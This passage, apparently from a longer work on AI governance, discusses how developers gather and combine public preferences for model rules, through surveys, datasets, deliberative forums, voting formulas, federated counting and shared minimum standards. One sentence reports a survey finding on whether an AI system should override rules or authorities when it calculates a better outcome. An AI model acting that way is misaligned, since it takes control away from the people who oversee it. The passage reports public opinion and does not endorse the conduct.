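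OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of at least five prompts and explained their rankings. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

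The 80% figure may overstate how well the Model Spec matches public opinion. OpenAI chose the prompts and acknowledges that the ranking model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model interpreted the Model Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training and not from the Model Spec.

Researchers and AI software turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which then went through OpenAI's internal review. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary of the announcement, lists what became of three of them:

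- OpenAI clarified that a model may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic or politician, as long as the content doesn't exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them.
- Many participants wanted more political content tailored to particular audiences. OpenAI declined because of the risk of large-scale targeting of individuals.
- A large share supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI deferred this until it had done more work on safeguards.

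OpenAI had a good reason to overrule its participants on tailored political content. The participants judged one answer at a time, and nobody asked them to consider how millions of personalised leaflets might affect an election. The company's failure to show them the final wording is harder to defend, since they had no chance to correct its interpretation of what they wanted.

Anthropic (2026) is a much larger survey that had less to do with the rules for Anthropic's models. It asked 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025 about their hopes and fears for AI and how they want it governed. About 71% wanted the government to be involved in AI development and regulation, and 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. When it published the survey, Anthropic pointed to its policy proposals, such as mandatory independent testing of advanced models, but did not announce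 any change to Claude's constitution. Anthropic also had an AI system interview 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries (Kirchner, *AI Use*).

### Data that any developer can use

A small developer may not be able to afford one of these exercises, but it can start from a public dataset of preferences that others have collected. *The PRISM alignment dataset* contains 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models. Each person's ratings are linked to a profile of their background and stated preferences, so a developer can check whose views it is using. Two of the samples, from Britain and the United States, match those countries' census figures.

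*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* introduces a larger dataset, Community Alignment, which Meta hosts. It has 233,319 comparisons that people in five countries made between answers. Its creators found that a model's answers to the same question tend to be so similar that people's choices among them don't reveal the main differences in their values. For example, if one annotator shares the illustrator's views and another shares her neighbour's, but both see four versions of "ask the artist first", they can only choose the version they think is best written. They would then appear in the data to agree about imitation. The creators therefore prompted models to produce answers that differ from each other, and alignment methods learned people's differing preferences much better from those.

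*Community Alignment*, the dataset's description page, reports more than 3,000 annotators. Several of them judged the same prompts, so a developer can apply different voting rules to the same people's choices. But a developer that downloads the data doesn't have to use it, and developers rarely disclose which preference data they train on, so it is hard to tell whether either dataset has influenced many commercial models.

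Public deliberations are clearer evidence of sharing because the companies take part openly. In November 2025, six companies (Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal) supported one forum on AI agents. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that the forum's 503 participants, from the United States and India, read briefing materials, discussed them in small groups and questioned experts. Outside academics and civil society organisations had checked the materials for balance.

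Participants were happy to let agents do low-risk tasks but wary of medical and financial ones. They became more open to those if the agent needed approval before finalising an action. The illustrator wants the same safeguard for nonrefundable tickets. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that people consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. Meta calls the forum a possible blueprint for further collaboration but doesn't name any product it changed as a result.

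More companies were due to join a second forum in 2026. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Understanding AI adoption* says its follow-up work will produce open reports and recommendations for the whole industry, which should be more useful to developers outside the group than a private briefing.

The Collective Intelligence Project runs a broader series called Global Dialogues. For 2025, its *Democracy and AI* reports more than 10,000 participants in six rounds across more than 70 countries, while its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports more than 6,000 in seven rounds. Participants across cultures wanted transparency, explanations and a way to challenge automated decisions, though other preferences varied by region. In one result, 58% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives, but only 28% agreed that an AI system should override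 rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome.

The organisation names Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes as users of the findings. It also turns public input into tests that any developer can run. For instance, about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives helped produce 400 prompts and 107 criteria for political bias, with more than 70% agreement across the groups. This is good evidence that several developers will consult one source. However, the evidence comes from the organisation itself, and the users it names applied the findings mainly to test assumptions and decide what to evaluate, rather than to let the public set a model's rules.

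### One record, many ways to count

Developers could share the raw preferences and leave each company to combine them. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a dataset that OpenAI's researchers published in January, works this way. It draws on the same group of about 1,000 people, who had also written and rated criteria for a good answer to each prompt. The full version keeps about 15,000 criteria, some of which contradict each other, for 986 prompts. A shorter version keeps up to four popular and compatible criteria per prompt.

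One prompt asks about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The full version has one criterion to avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another to include relevant Islamic context. The shorter version contains neither. It is easier to use, but a developer that had only this version wouldn't know that people had disagreed about religion. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views in the group.

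Even with the full record, somebody has to choose a formula for combining the ratings. Hitzig and colleagues multiply a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If one person writes a criterion and rates it 8, it counts for 8. If 16 people give another criterion an average of 5, it counts for 5 × 2 = 10, more than the first. A developer that ignored the number of raters would rank the first criterion higher. The researchers say their formula isn't necessarily the best and invite others to try their own.

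In a follow-up study with 982 people, the full and short versions put pairs of answers in the same order about 90% of the time. Each matched the crowd's overall ranking for about three-quarters of the pairs, but matched an individual's choice only a little over 60% of the time. So the way of combining may matter less than expected for ordinary answers. But the study didn't focus on cases where the criteria conflict, which is where the formula matters most. In the nine-person example, three developers with identical rankings could still adopt three different policies by using different voting rules.

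A shared record lets outsiders easily check such choices by repeating the calculation and seeing how a different rule would have changed the result, though it doesn't oblige the developers to agree.

### Adding up votes without sharing them

Developers may be unwilling or legally unable to hand over what their customers told them. Federated methods let them share only totals. In the split between two developers, each would count its own customers' preferences and send three results to a coordinator:

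| Comparison | First developer's customers | Second developer's customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 4–0 | 0–5 | 4–5 |
| A against C | 4–0 | 0–5 | 4–5 |
| B against C | 4–0 | 2–3 | 6–3 |

B beats both A and C in the totals, so the coordinator finds the policy that both developers missed, and neither developer has to send a list of who voted for what. But they must send their totals, not just their winners. If the coordinator knew only that one group chose A and the other chose C, it would have no reason to consider B.

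Totals can still reveal personal views. All four of the first developer's customers agree, so its column discloses each one's complete ranking. Larger groups reduce this risk, as does adding a little random noise to each total. The developers can also hide their individual totals. Each pair of developers agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its total and the other subtracts. The numbers cancel when the coordinator adds everything up, so it learns only the sum. With only two developers, this doesn't keep their totals secret from each other, because each can subtract its own from the sum.

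Developers could train a shared reward model in a similar way. Each would train a copy on its own annotators' comparisons and send the coordinator only the changes to the model's parameters, which the coordinator would average. Google has used this technique, federated learning, to improve its phone keyboard without collecting everything people type. Rival AI companies would find it harder to agree on one reward model than to train it this way.

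Federated counting is better at protecting privacy than at producing a fair count. A developer could invent customers who prefer the policy that suits it, and the coordinator would have no ballots to inspect. Someone who uses both services might be counted twice. If the illustrator avoids image generators, she won't be counted, even though the decision is about work like hers. An auditor could look for invented customers, and a separate sample of people who use neither service could include her, but both measures bring back some of the central organisation that the method was meant to avoid.

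### A common minimum

Developers could also agree on a minimum standard, which each could choose to exceed. If the minimum for image generators were B, the first developer would have to give up A and would probably adopt B, while the second could keep its stricter ban. Three of the nine people would get their favourite policy from their own service and six would get their second choice, for a total of 12 points. That is one more point than if both adopted B, and no service would imitate a living artist without consent.

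The Stanford forum's participants seem to want something similar for AI agents. They wanted disclosure and approval for risky actions, which could be common rules, but they also preferred agents that adapt to a user's culture over standardised ones. They wanted agents to ask users about local norms rather than guess from location or language. OpenAI likewise suggests that future work could define several sets of defaults for people with different values.

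A minimum protects the illustrator only if nearly every developer follows it, because a developer that didn't could advertise unrestricted imitation and attract customers from the rest. A minimum can also be too strict. If it included every safeguard that any group wanted, developers and users would have little left to vary.

Competition law is another difficulty, because a minimum is an agreement among rivals about what they will sell. Austin (2026) reports in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that the leading AI companies have called antitrust law the biggest obstacle to cooperating on safety. A voluntary accord the companies signed at the White House in September 2026 approves regular meetings to set safety standards, but Austin points out that the administration could still threaten to enforce antitrust law against cooperation it dislikes.

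### The case for a single process

A single process would give every developer the same answer, so the illustrator's protection wouldn't depend on which image generator her neighbour uses. It would also remove the disadvantage of adopting B first. A developer that adopts B alone may lose customers who want A, but if all developers adopt B, those customers can't switch to one that offers A.

A shared process would also take much less of the public's time. If 50 developers each asked 1,000 people to deliberate for two hours, the public would spend 100,000 hours. One shared exercise of the same size would take 2,000 hours, so its organisers could give participants several days and better information. Most small developers will never run an exercise of their own, so without a shared process they would probably not consult the public at all.

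*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a single citizens' assembly to decide how fast companies should develop the most advanced AI. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. The pace of AI suits a central decision because nobody can choose a slower pace for themselves alone. But an assembly without government backing would need another way to make companies comply.

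### Capture, uniformity and exit

If all developers share a single process, whoever controls its funding, agenda or choice of participants could influence every AI model at once. Austin gives a current example of this danger, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up to coordinate safety tests before release and reports of incidents. The companies will fund it, and they compare it to FINRA, the American financial industry's self-regulator. But a government agency oversees FINRA, and nobody will oversee the new body. It won't combine the public's preferences, but the same companies might well fund a process that does.

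Governments could also capture the process. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (Frazier and McMullan, 2026) describes the US government's growing interest in the values that AI models express, and argues that regulating the content of a model's constitution would conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. That would limit an American government's power to impose the outcome of a central process, even if the public had reached it fairly.

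Supporters of a central process can reply that companies already control the separate ones, since each company picks the questions and decides which answers to adopt. Public funding, randomly chosen participants and a published record of the votes would make a central body harder to control than OpenAI's internal review. Still, no institution in Anthropic's survey had the trust of a majority. Independent experts were trusted most, at 43%, compared with 20% each for the federal government and international bodies.

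The body would also have to decide whose votes count for more. Bachmann and colleagues expect the right weights to differ between stages of development and want the public to set them. The weights can change the result. If the three people who rank C first are working artists and each of their votes counts three times, C beats B nine to six and A eleven to four. Artists have more at stake than card buyers, so some extra weight is reasonable, but it isn't obvious how much.

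Uniform rules have drawbacks even if nobody captures the process. One mistake would affect every model, and people couldn't discover it by comparing models governed differently. A worldwide vote could also let large countries decide how a chatbot discusses religion in small ones. This is a strong objection to central decisions about tone, advice and most other things that users can set for themselves. It is much weaker for imitation, since a drawing that a model makes in one country can compete with the artist's work in another.

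A person who dislikes a central decision also can't avoid it by switching developers. With separate processes, a user who finds one chatbot preachy can switch to another, which gives the company a reason to find out why she left. But switching protects only customers, and the people who most need a say in how a model treats others are often not its customers. Since no one could opt out of a central decision by switching, the process should include a way to reopen it, such as regular new votes.
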